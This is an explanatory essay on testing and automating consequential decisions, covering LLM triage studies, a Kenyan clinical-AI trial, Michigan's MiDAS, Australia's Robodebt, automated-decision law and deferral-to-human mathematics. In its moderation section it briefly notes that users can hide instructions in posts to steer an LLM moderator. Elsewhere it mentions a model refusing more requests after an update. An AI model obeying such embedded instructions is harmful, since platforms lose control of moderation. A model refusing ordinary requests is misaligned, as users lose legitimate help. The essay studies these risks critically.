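*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, compared three models' answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the best answers, but all three models sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that this test used 60 written cases under 16 conditions each, for 960 responses, and describes significant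 limitations in directing patients with acute problems to the right care.

OpenAI objected, according to Medical Economics, that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single prompt. That objection is reasonable, and it also supports testing with users. Testing the models alone overstated their performance in Bean and colleagues' experiment, and OpenAI's complaint is that a test without users can also understate it.

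The evidence on doctors is more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors with AI didn't clearly do better than the AI alone. Doctors may have gained more than Bean and colleagues' participants because they know which symptoms matter and can judge a suggestion. None of these tests measured what members of the public decide with a newer model's help, so they don't show whether the gap has closed.

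### A trial at work, and the objection that trials are too slow

Some effects of an AI system appear only when people use it at work, as Agweyu and colleagues' trial in Kenya shows. Clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma, provide much of the country's primary care. The trial randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without a tool that used GPT-4o to check their notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. It enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 clinics, and researchers phoned them 3 and 14 days later.

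The expert panel rated notes from officers who had the tool as clearly better, with the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan about 1.7 times as high. Yet treatment failed for 2.2% of these officers' patients and 2.0% of other officers' patients. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate showed fewer failures with the tool, but it was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so better notes don't necessarily mean better treatment.

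An earlier study of 39,849 visits in the same clinic network found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with a nearly identical tool, according to OpenAI, which makes the model and took part in the study. An agency that relied only on that study could easily have assumed that patients would recover more often.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed 19.5% and ignored 23.2%, and the panel considered their response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Experts evaluating the alerts alone would have rated the tool excellent without learning how rarely officers fully followed its advice.

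Even this trial was too small to detect rare harms. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, and they estimate that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

A common objection is that such trials take so long that nobody uses the model any more by the time the results appear. Agweyu and colleagues' paper came out about a year after the last patient enrolled, and they call their results a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate. A model can also change during a trial. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run randomised trials of AI. One had seen a model refuse more requests after an update, with no way to get the old version back. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises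 researchers to fix the model version for the whole study and to treat the result as evidence about that set-up.

The objection is strong for a chatbot that its maker updates every few months. It's much weaker for a fraud model like the benefits agency's, which changes only when the agency retrains it. Some findings should also hold after the model changes. If officers ignore good alerts because they're busy, they may ignore more accurate ones too. Other findings may not hold, since a newer chatbot might ask patients for the facts that Bean and colleagues' participants left out. It makes sense to repeat the quick tests often and save the slow ones for questions about people and outcomes. Researchers currently do few of the slow ones. Of the 61 studies reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Outpatient Primary Care*, only five had reached a trial and six described tools in use.

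### A workable order

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how the clinics in Kenya evaluated their AI tool in stages. The first version gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. The clinics' own staff audited 100 randomly chosen cases before developing the tool further, and the large study and the randomised trial came later.

The benefits agency could do something similar. In the first week it would score the model on held-out claims, separately for each group of claimants, and have specialists recheck some of the labels. Over the next month, specialists would grade a random sample of summaries without knowing who wrote them. If they found serious errors, the agency would fix the model before spending its caseworkers' time.

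The next step is an experiment in which the agency's own caseworkers decide closed files that specialists have already decided again. Some caseworkers would work with the summaries and some without, and a few of the recommendations would be deliberately wrong. The agency could then compare caseworkers alone, the model alone and the two together. The experiment takes perhaps two months and can't hurt a claimant, because nobody acts on the answers.

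The agency would introduce the model into live work only after that, in a randomly chosen half of its offices, without changing the version during the trial. It would count wrongful refusals and late payments as well as the fraud it caught. Specialists would recheck a random sample of decisions in every office, because some wronged claimants never appeal. The agency should arrange beforehand for someone to reopen any wrongful refusals the specialists find.

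When the model changes, the agency can repeat the scoring and the expert grading within weeks, using some old files and some new ones. It should repeat the caseworker experiment if the screen or the style of advice has changed. A new workplace trial makes sense when the model's role changes, for example if managers decide its recommendation no longer needs a caseworker's approval.

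## Letting the system decide without human review

An agency that stops requiring a caseworker to approve each refusal makes decisions faster and at lower cost, but it loses the person who might have noticed that a claimant was honest. It then finds wrongful refusals only after they take effect, and the harm depends on how many people it wrongly refuses before someone finds the fault and stops the refusals.

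### How a fully automatic system runs

Suppose the invented benefits agency lets its system refuse flagged claims without anyone reading them. Before launch, staff set the threshold and list the claims the system is not allowed to decide, such as those from people who have told the agency they are in hospital. Every night the system scores the day's claims, applies the rules, stops payments and sends letters. It also stores the facts it used, the version of the model and rules, and the result, so that an engineer can reproduce the decision.

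Staff see samples and totals instead of files, so they are limited to what Baum and Laux call anticipatory and delayed correction.

The sample should come mostly from decisions that hurt someone. If a specialist rechecks 50 decisions drawn from all claims, about three will be refusals, and one or two of those will be wrongful. If she rechecks 50 refusals, about 21 will be wrongful, because 42% of the agency's flagged claimants are honest. She also needs evidence the system didn't have, such as a payslip or a phone call to the claimant. If she checks only that the program applied its rules to the facts on file, she will approve a refusal based on a wrong income figure.

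An alarm for drift compares today's numbers with past ones. The agency handles about 400 claims each working day and normally flags about 27. Chance alone makes that number vary, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.0685 × 0.9315), or about 5. An engineer might set the alarm to go off at three standard deviations above normal, or more than 42 flags in a day. A broken data feed that doubled the flags would usually set it off the same day, while a rise from 27 to 33 flags a day would take about a month to set it off. A fault that has been there since launch would never set it off, because the past numbers used for comparison already include the fault.

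Someone on duty needs the authority to stop the system without waiting for a committee. The agency must decide beforehand what happens to claims while the system is off, since holding them all would hurt honest people too. Shutting the system off must also stop any process that acts on its past decisions, such as debt collection.

| Safeguard | Faults it can find | How late | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
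| Trial run on old claims | Rules that give absurd results | Before launch | Errors that the old files share |
| Daily alarm | Sudden changes in data or results | Hours to weeks | Faults present since launch |
| Monthly sample with fresh evidence | Wrong facts and bad rules | Weeks | Rare errors |
| Appeals and complaints | Errors that claimants know about and can prove | Weeks to years | People who never got the letter |
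| Outside audit | Unlawful or unfair rules | Often years | Whatever the agency doesn't disclose |

The longer a fault goes unconfirmed, the more people it harms. If a fault wrongly refuses 20 extra people a day, the agency checks a sample of decisions once a month, and managers need two weeks to confirm the problem, nearly 900 people could lose their money before it is confirmed.

### The case for full automation

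Cost and volume are the usual reasons to automate. According to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), Australia's welfare department used to find about 300,000 mismatches a year between the income people had declared and their tax records, but it could afford to investigate only about 20,000. An automated process could also reach the people in the other 280,000 cases, some of whom had presumably been overpaid while others had done nothing wrong.

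Speed can help claimants as well. When the UK's Department for Work and Pensions approves low-risk advances automatically, people with no money get paid without waiting for an employee to open the file.

A program gives two claimants with identical records the same result, but two caseworkers may disagree, and the same caseworker may decide differently at the end of the week. However, a mistaken rule in the program affects every claimant's file, whereas a caseworker's mistaken belief affects only the files she handles.

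An underrated advantage of full automation is that an engineer can rerun past decisions. If she discovers that the program misread foreign bank statements for six weeks, she can correct the fault, rerun every claim from those weeks and list the people whose result changes. A manager could not rerun the decisions of 40 caseworkers this way. The method works only if the agency kept the inputs and the old versions of the program, and it repeats any error in the inputs.

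These advantages matter most when a mistake does little damage. Suppose each review costs the agency £10 and reviews prevent one wrongful decision in every 500 cases. The agency then pays £5,000 for each mistake it prevents, which is far too much if the mistake is a late £15 refund but cheap if it is an eviction. Automation is also safer when the agency can reverse a decision before it harms the person, and when the agency reliably hears about its errors. If someone finds a legitimate email in her spam folder, she moves it back, and the filter's owner learns of the mistake the same day. But a woman wrongly accused of fraud may have moved house and never seen the accusation, so the agency may not learn of its error.

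An agency can meet these conditions for one decision but not another. If the hypothetical agency automatically pays its 93,150 unflagged claims, it loses money on 1,000 frauds but denies no honest claimant a payment. Automatically refusing the 6,850 flagged claims would wrongly deny money to people who can least afford to lose it.

### Michigan's MiDAS

On 1 October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud, decide cases and collect penalties. The system used fixed rules, not a model trained on past cases. State law defined fraud as an overpayment caused by an intentional misrepresentation, so finding fraud required judging the claimant's intent, and Michigan removed people from that step. A contractor recommended automation partly to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud",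 according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*.

MiDAS compared people's benefits with the wages their employers reported for each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly figures, the program divided the wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. One claimant, Khadija Cole, got a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. Under this method, a person who worked only in April and claimed benefits in June would appear to have worked while claiming.

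The program then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. If she ticked "I needed the money", the rules produced a finding of fraud, even if she had denied any intention to deceive. They did the same if she didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

Many people had little chance to answer the questionnaires. Those who had chosen paperless contact received an email that told them to check their online account but did not mention fraud. MiDAS searched six years back, so it sent questionnaires to people who had stopped claiming long before and might have moved. When letters came back undeliverable, the agency did not mark the address as out of date, and MiDAS kept sending mail there.

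The penalty could be four times the overpayment, with interest at 1% a month. The agency told Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff in the case, to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. If people didn't pay, the agency took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

Claimants sued in April 2015, 18 months after launch, and the agency turned off automatic fraud decisions that August. The federal Department of Labor reported in November 2015 that Michigan had broken federal law, partly because it found people had committed intentional fraud without having staff assess their credibility and intent. In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93% of the findings checked by then were wrong. The agency finished its review in August 2017, nearly four years after launch.

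Turning off the decisions didn't stop the collection. The agency was still taking money from the wages of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, in July 2016. (She later admitted the alleged fraud in a court settlement, so her case is evidence about the delay, not about the error.)

MiDAS probably played a part in the fraud cases of about 50,000 people, although the court, relying on a state spreadsheet, put the number at 67,740. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives 49,910 people, some with several cases. The agency reviewed 62,784 cases and counted another 4,955 already resolved on appeal, for a total of 67,739. That is one short of the court's figure, so the spreadsheet probably listed cases rather than people.

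Appeals covered only about 7% of those cases, so an agency that judged MiDAS by its appeals would have missed nearly all the damage.

### What Michigan's two error rates can show

The review separated cases that the program had decided by itself from cases it had started and then referred to an investigator.

| | Fully automatic | Partly human |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
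| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed, roughly | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Cases weren't assigned to the two groups at random, and the investigators may have received cases with better evidence, so the comparison can't establish that they halved the error rate.

The reviewers also reversed every finding based on an unanswered questionnaire. That was fair, since failing to reply doesn't prove intent, but it raises the reversal rate wherever such findings were common. The Department of Labor found that most of the intentional-fraud cases it examined were automatic findings based on a missing reply. If 70% of the fully automatic cases were of this kind, a 50% reversal rate among the rest would bring the overall rate to 85%. That 50% is not far from the investigators' 44%.

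According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. They may still have had to repay those benefits, but they didn't owe a penalty of up to four times the amount.

The stronger finding is that the partly human cases were often wrong. In May 2017, when it had reviewed about half of them, the agency explained its reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, it had averaged wages over a whole quarter. Another 15% came from new information that staff obtained after reaching the claimant. The investigators had worked with the same averaged wages as the program, and staff could use the same decision rules when they made fraud decisions, so they could repeat the program's errors.

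It is hard to tell which cases involved a human. The agency once estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings might have been automatic, but its final review put the figure at 64%. Its computer recorded automatic steps under the word "batch". In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in his old handwritten answers and opened the file. About four hours later, an automatic step recorded as "batch" moved the case from awaiting a decision to closed. Yet one employee testified that she saw no evidence of an automatic decision, and another swore that she had decided the case herself. An agency that wants to know what its staff did should record which facts they opened and changed, as well as whose name is on the file.

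MiDAS also had problems beyond its rules. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a major problem with importing data, which often led the system to accuse people based on incomplete information. Comparing record counts before and after the import might have revealed this in a day.

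Michigan agreed to have trained employees review every potential fraud case. According to *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency also agreed to tie wages to particular weeks, send fraud decisions by post as well as email, and delay collection during an appeal. In cases based on averaged wages, using weekly figures may have mattered more than adding human review.

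### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's welfare department made the same arithmetic mistake on a larger scale. From July 2015 it took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what they had declared. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and truthfully declared no earnings while on benefits for the other half. Her tax record would show A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight over the year. The department would conclude she had hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, A$6,500 in all.

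Compliance officers used to investigate such mismatches, and the department could use its legal powers to get pay records from employers. Under the new system, the department sent an automatic letter and left the claimant to find the records, some of them several years old. If she didn't respond or left gaps, the program filled in the missing pay figures with the average. Glenn, then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reported that the department expected about 783,000 such interventions in 2016–17, 39 times the old number.

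*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) reports that the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during this online phase. The commission also found that the program had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A compliance officer, by contrast, could have asked a claimant whether she had worked all year.

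The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Some people who objected to the settlement told the court of suicidal thoughts, and one mother wrote that her son had killed himself after a demand for a debt she says he didn't owe.

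The errors came to light quickly, but the scheme continued. The Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and January 2017. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. The government didn't stop raising debts solely on averaged income until November 2019, after doing so for more than four years.

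The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 shows how an audit can miss the main fault. Glenn found that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made its decision. He also rejected the popular claim of a 20% error rate. In about 20% of cases the department had raised no debt after contact with the claimant, and he pointed out that the old manual process had a similar figure. But that figure couldn't include people who never responded, or people who owed less than the department demanded but still owed something. Glenn recognised that averaging could overstate a debt, and he recommended clearer letters and more help with evidence, but he didn't ask whether averaged income was a lawful basis for a debt. The fault wasn't only his, because according to Murray and colleagues, a government department failed to give him adequate information.

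An officer with the time and power to get payslips would have cleared many people in the Robodebt scheme. This supports part of the commission's message, which Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up as "There should have been a human in the loop". But in the scheme's first year, before the online system existed, staff applied the same approach by hand to about 100,000 mismatches. The government later admitted that averaged tax data gave it no proper legal basis for a debt, so having an employee sign every letter wouldn't have made the debts lawful.

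The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell people when they automate decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and publish the rules so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions. Anyone who had done casual work could have spotted the problem if they had seen the averaging rule. In June 2026, a judge approved a further government settlement of A$548.5 million. The total cost had passed A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026).

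### Moderation by written policy

MiDAS and Robodebt used rigid rules that an outsider could check line by line. A newer way to automate decisions is to write the policy in ordinary language and give it to a language model. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) examines this method for moderating posts on platforms. A moderator writes a rule such as "remove threats, but allow people to report threats they have received". The program sends the rule and a post to the model, which returns a label. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025 for this purpose, also returns an explanation.

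This approach is attractive because a platform can change its policy by editing a sentence, without collecting new labels or retraining anything. A model can also take context into account, which MiDAS could not.

Neumann and colleagues object that a written policy doesn't reliably control the model. The developer's instructions to the model take priority over the platform's, and users can hide instructions of their own in posts. Specialists and moderators also work out a policy over months of argument about hard cases, and the result has to fit into one text written for a machine. In volunteer communities, members who no longer apply the rules may also lose the knowledge they need to revise them.

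The paper offers these points as arguments and doesn't document a failure like Michigan's. It also says that platforms were not yet widely letting such models moderate independently. It concludes that models should only assist people, because a model can't take responsibility for removing a post. That seems too strong for routine cases. MiDAS couldn't take responsibility either, and the remedy there was to hold the agency responsible. A platform can answer for automatic removals if it tells users about them, restores posts quickly and has people to hear appeals. A hidden joke is easy to restore, but banning an account that someone uses to run a business is much more serious, and a platform has less excuse for leaving that decision to a model.

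A one-word edit to the policy text can change thousands of decisions, so the platform should treat every edit as a new release and run it on last month's posts first. If the platform handles a million posts a day and an edit changes the result for 0.3% of them, that is 3,000 posts a day, and a moderator could read 200 of them before the change goes live. Rerunning past decisions is harder than with fixed rules. The platform has to save the exact policy text and model version, and even then the model may give a different answer to the same post, or its supplier may withdraw the old version.

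### When the law allows it

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This clearly covers a refusal of benefits but not a film recommendation. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A benefits agency would normally need a law to authorise automation, because someone who needs the benefits can't freely consent.

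The Court of Justice of the European Union's SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made it harder to avoid the GDPR's limits on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an employee press a button at the end. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a credit agency, to explain her credit score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that the score itself counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation because it made no decision, and the lender couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

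The court set no percentage for how often a lender must follow the score before Article 22 applies. For the invented agency, the safe reading is that Article 22 still applies if a caseworker upholds nearly every flag. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets separate requirements for human oversight.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to clarify when solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. A designer would need to check whether the change has become law before relying on it.

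The UK has already loosened its version of these rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in UK law from February 2026. Organisations can now make significant decisions automatically on most of the usual legal grounds, though tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so a routine signature may not be enough in the UK either. The change moves much of the protection from before the decision to after it, which does little for people who don't read the notice.

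The United States has no general federal equivalent, so people there have relied on older law, and they may lose in court even when they can show that an automatic system was faulty. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan saw strong evidence that MiDAS had denied people due process, the constitutional right to fair notice and a hearing. It still refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, because people had received different notices and different amounts of human attention. In 2023 an appeals court dismissed the four remaining plaintiffs' claims against two supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc.*, published on FindLaw. These four had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful.

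Some states have specific rules, and these change often. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on AI in important decisions, then in 2025 postponed its start to June 2026. A designer therefore needs to look up the current text.

California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare. The rules, which don't bind public agencies, require businesses to notify people beforehand and, with exceptions, let them opt out. They gave businesses already using such technology until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business avoids these duties if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret the system's output, considers it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. A Michigan investigator who applied the same decision rules to the same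 averaged wages would probably have failed that test.

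## Choosing which decisions a person reviews

An agency can let its system decide the clear claims and pass the rest to a caseworker, an arrangement researchers call deferral. DWP appears to do this with benefit advances. Which claims go to a caseworker matters a great deal, because a claimant whose claim the system decides is no better protected than she would be under full automation.

### When a review is worth its cost

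*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the usual rule for deferral to C.-K. Chow in 1957. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule, in which a program should hand over a case when the expected loss from its own answer is at least the loss from handing the case over. The expected loss is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause.

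Suppose the invented benefits agency puts the cost of wrongly stopping an honest claimant's payment at 1,000 units, the cost of wrongly paying a fraudulent claim at 400, and the cost of a review at 60. If *p* is the probability that a claim is fraudulent, the agency's options have these expected losses:

- Pay without review: 400*p*
- Refuse without review: 1,000(1 − *p*)
- Review by a caseworker who is never wrong: 60

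With no reviewers, the agency would do best to pay every claim with *p* below 0.71 and refuse the others. With a perfect reviewer, it should review every claim with *p* between 0.15 and 0.94. Below 0.15, 400*p* is less than 60, so paying the claim unread is better than reviewing it. Above 0.94, 1,000(1 − *p*) is less than 60, so refusing the claim unread is better.

Real caseworkers make mistakes. One who is wrong in 10% of cases, whether the claim is honest or fraudulent, adds her own errors to the cost of her time:

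60 + 0.1 × 400*p* + 0.1 × 1,000(1 − *p*) = 160 − 60*p*

Comparing this with the two automatic options gives a much narrower range.

| How often the reviewer is wrong | Expected loss from review | Review when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | 0.15 and 0.94 |
| 10% of cases | 160 − 60*p* | 0.35 and 0.89 |
| 20% of cases | 260 − 120*p* | 0.50 and 0.84 |

The lower limit moves further than the upper one because most claimants near it are honest, and refusing an honest claimant is the more expensive mistake. At *p* = 0.30, paying a claim without review costs 120 on average, while a review by the caseworker who errs in 10% of cases costs 142. If reviewers are wrong about 40% of the time, no claim is worth sending to them.

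*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once a probability is past the threshold, its exact value doesn't change the decision. The agency with the 10% reviewer refuses claims at 0.92 and 0.99 alike, so its engineers should worry most about getting the probabilities right near 0.35 and 0.89.

### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose 6,000 claims a year have *p* spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.89, but the caseworkers can read only 3,000. The agency should pick the claims where a review saves the most compared with the better automatic option. The saving is largest at *p* = 0.71, where paying and refusing are equally bad and a review saves about 169 units, and it falls to zero at both ends of the range. The best 3,000 claims to review are therefore those between about 0.53 and 0.80, and reading them saves 50% more than reading 3,000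 picked at random.

Of the other 3,000 claims, the system would pay about 2,000 and refuse about 1,000 without anyone reading them. Roughly 150 of the people refused would be honest. The same calculation supports hiring more reviewers, since one more review at the edge of the narrower range would save about 84 units more than it costs.

Many agencies would put all 6,000 claims in a queue instead. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this situation and makes the cost of deferral depend on the length of the queue, because each added case delays others. If a day's wait costs 10 units per claim and the queue is ten days long, a review costs 160 units instead of 60, and the range worth reviewing shrinks to about 0.57 to 0.79. A cost-minimising system would then refuse more people's claims without review whenever staff holidays lengthened the queue. An agency that finds this unacceptable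 can forbid automatic refusals and pay any claims it can't review in time, but it will then pay more fraudulent ones.

### Learning to defer

The calculation so far assumes that a caseworker is equally reliable on all claims with the same *p*. But she may be excellent at reading payslips and poor at judging a self-employed plumber's accounts. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that automation includes choosing which cases to give the algorithm, and that choosing well requires estimating both human and machine error for each case.

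A rule based only on *p* would treat two claims with *p* = 0.40 identically, even if only one is worth reviewing. Paying either claim unread has an expected loss of 160. If caseworkers get 2% of payslip claims wrong, reviewing one costs about 75, so it's worth doing. If they get 25% of self-employed claims wrong, reviewing one costs 250, so the agency does better to pay it unread.

Learning to defer is a way to train a model to make this distinction. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe the standard version, which builds on work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. The model produces a score for each possible answer and one more for "defer". In training, an algorithm adjusts the model to raise the score of the correct answer, and to raise the "defer" score as well on cases that the human expert got right. In use,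 the system takes whichever option scores highest. The ideal result is to defer a case *x* whenever

P(expert is right | *x*) ≥ P(model is right | *x*)

The expert may make fewer errors than even the best possible model, since she may know something that isn't in the data. But this version counts only errors. It leaves out the cost of a caseworker's time and counts a wrongful refusal as no worse than a wrongful payment, so an agency would have to add its own figures for staff time and its own weights for each kind of error.

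It would also need records of what its reviewers decided, together with the correct answer for each case. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists recorded expert answers among its assumptions, and notes that missing answers, changes in experts' behaviour or limits on their availability would require a different set-up. For a benefits agency, the correct answers are harder to get. If its files record only what the caseworker concluded, her decision also serves as the "correct" answer, so she appears to be right every time. A model trained on those files would learn to defer to caseworkers far too often. The agency would need specialists to decide a few thousand old claims again without seeing the first decision.

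A reviewer's accuracy also changes over time. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) and correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' method therefore uses the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers when deciding whether to defer a case to her, and sends her fewer cases when she is doing badly. It beat the standard version at classifying photographs, diagnosing chest X-rays and detecting hate speech. The experts in these tests were simulated, although their accuracy on the photographs followed that of real labellers.

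The method relies on finding out fairly soon whether the reviewer was right. At a benefits agency, the answer may come from an appeal eight months later, if it comes at all. There is also something uncomfortable about a claimant losing her chance of a human review because her file arrived just before lunch. (A better response to a tired caseworker may be to give her a break.)

Once the system is running, the agency sees caseworkers' decisions only on the claims the system defers to them. If the system stopped deferring claims from self-employed people because caseworkers used to handle them badly, the agency would get no new evidence of how well caseworkers handle those claims after retraining.

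### What the calculation can get wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are significantly wrong.

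The errors are most harmful when they fall on one group. Suppose caseworkers were once too suspicious of some claimants, and a model trained on their decisions gives those people's claims a *p* of 0.92 when the true figure is 0.70. The system refuses the claims without review because 0.92 is above the upper limit of 0.89. Three in ten of the people refused are honest, so the average loss is 300 units per claim, compared with 118 for a review. These claims are close to the point where a review is most valuable.

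*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) finds that letting a model abstain on uncertain cases usually improves its average accuracy but can widen the gap between groups. Suppose a model is wrong on 8% of group A's claims and 14% of group B's, and the agency has nine A claims for every B claim. Once uncertain claims go to human reviewers, the model is wrong on 2% of the A claims and 12% of the B claims it still decides, in the same nine-to-one mix. The overall error rate falls from 8.6% to 3%, but errors go from being 1.75 times as likely for group B as for group A to six times as likely. The paper also finds that abstaining can work well if the model is equally accurate for each group before it abstains. Because the overall error rate can hide a widening gap, an agency should compare the groups' error rates both before deferral and among the claims the model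 still decides.

Thresholds don't always transfer to a new site either. Researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service without letting it affect patients' care. The data had shifted enough to require a new threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

#### Confident mistakes

A system that refers only uncertain cases to a person never refers its confident mistakes. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, an AI system scored mammograms for cancer risk from 1 to 10, and 26 of the 1,254 breast cancers studied had the lowest score. Twenty-three of these were interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result. Some may not have been visible on the mammogram, in which case a low score was reasonable. Radiologists had found the other three at screening,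 so those cancers were visible to a person and the low score was wrong.

A better model may not remove the problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of one mammography system. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) with the top score stayed at about 45%.

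*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, similar cases have different answers, and more training data may not help because the deciding fact isn't recorded. In novelty rejection, the case is unlike anything in the training data. A probability near 0.5 can reveal ambiguity, but a model may give a very confident answer to an unfamiliar kind of claim, such as one from a worker paid partly in company shares. The agency can add a separate filter that compares each new claim with the training data and sends unusual ones to a person, whatever their score, though this filter won't catch an ordinary-looking claim that contains one wrong number.

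#### Harm that the costs leave out

The figure of 1,000 units is an average, and the harm might be 5,000 for a woman about to be evicted. With that figure and a caseworker who errs in 10% of cases, the system should refuse without review only above about 0.98. The lower limit also rises, from 0.35 to 0.65, because the caseworker's wrongful refusals now do so much harm that paying without review is safer. More review therefore isn't always better for people with the most to lose, and the agency can protect many of them by paying them without review.

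The choice of whose losses to count matters even more. Suppose the agency counts only its own money, and a wrongful refusal costs it 50 units in staff time on appeals. It would refuse everybody with *p* above 0.11 and review nobody, since a review costs 60 units and the expected loss of the better automatic option never exceeds about 44. This would result from the losses the agency chose to count, even with the formula working as designed. People outside the engineering team, preferably including some who have been wrongly refused, should therefore set the costs, and the agency should publish them.

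### Other ways to choose cases

An agency can also **review a random sample** of automatic decisions. A 5% sample leaves most claimants unprotected, but it can reveal confident mistakes and errors concentrated in one group. If the system refuses claims at an average *p* of 0.95, about 5 in a random 100 of the people refused should be honest. If specialists find 20, the agency knows the probabilities are wrong. The sample also provides the missing evidence about how well reviewers handle claims the system no longer defers.

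**Reviewing every adverse decision** is simpler and easy to explain to the public. The system may pay a claim by itself, but a person must review any refusal. Michigan adopted a version of this rule after MiDAS failed.

This rule looks wasteful by the agency's own costs. Of 1,000 claims with *p* = 0.95, 50 are honest. A caseworker who is wrong in 10% of cases would clear 45 of the honest claims, saving 45,000 units. She would also pay 95 fraudulent claims, which would cost 38,000 units, and her time would cost another 60,000. The agency would be 53,000 units worse off than if it had refused every claim without review.

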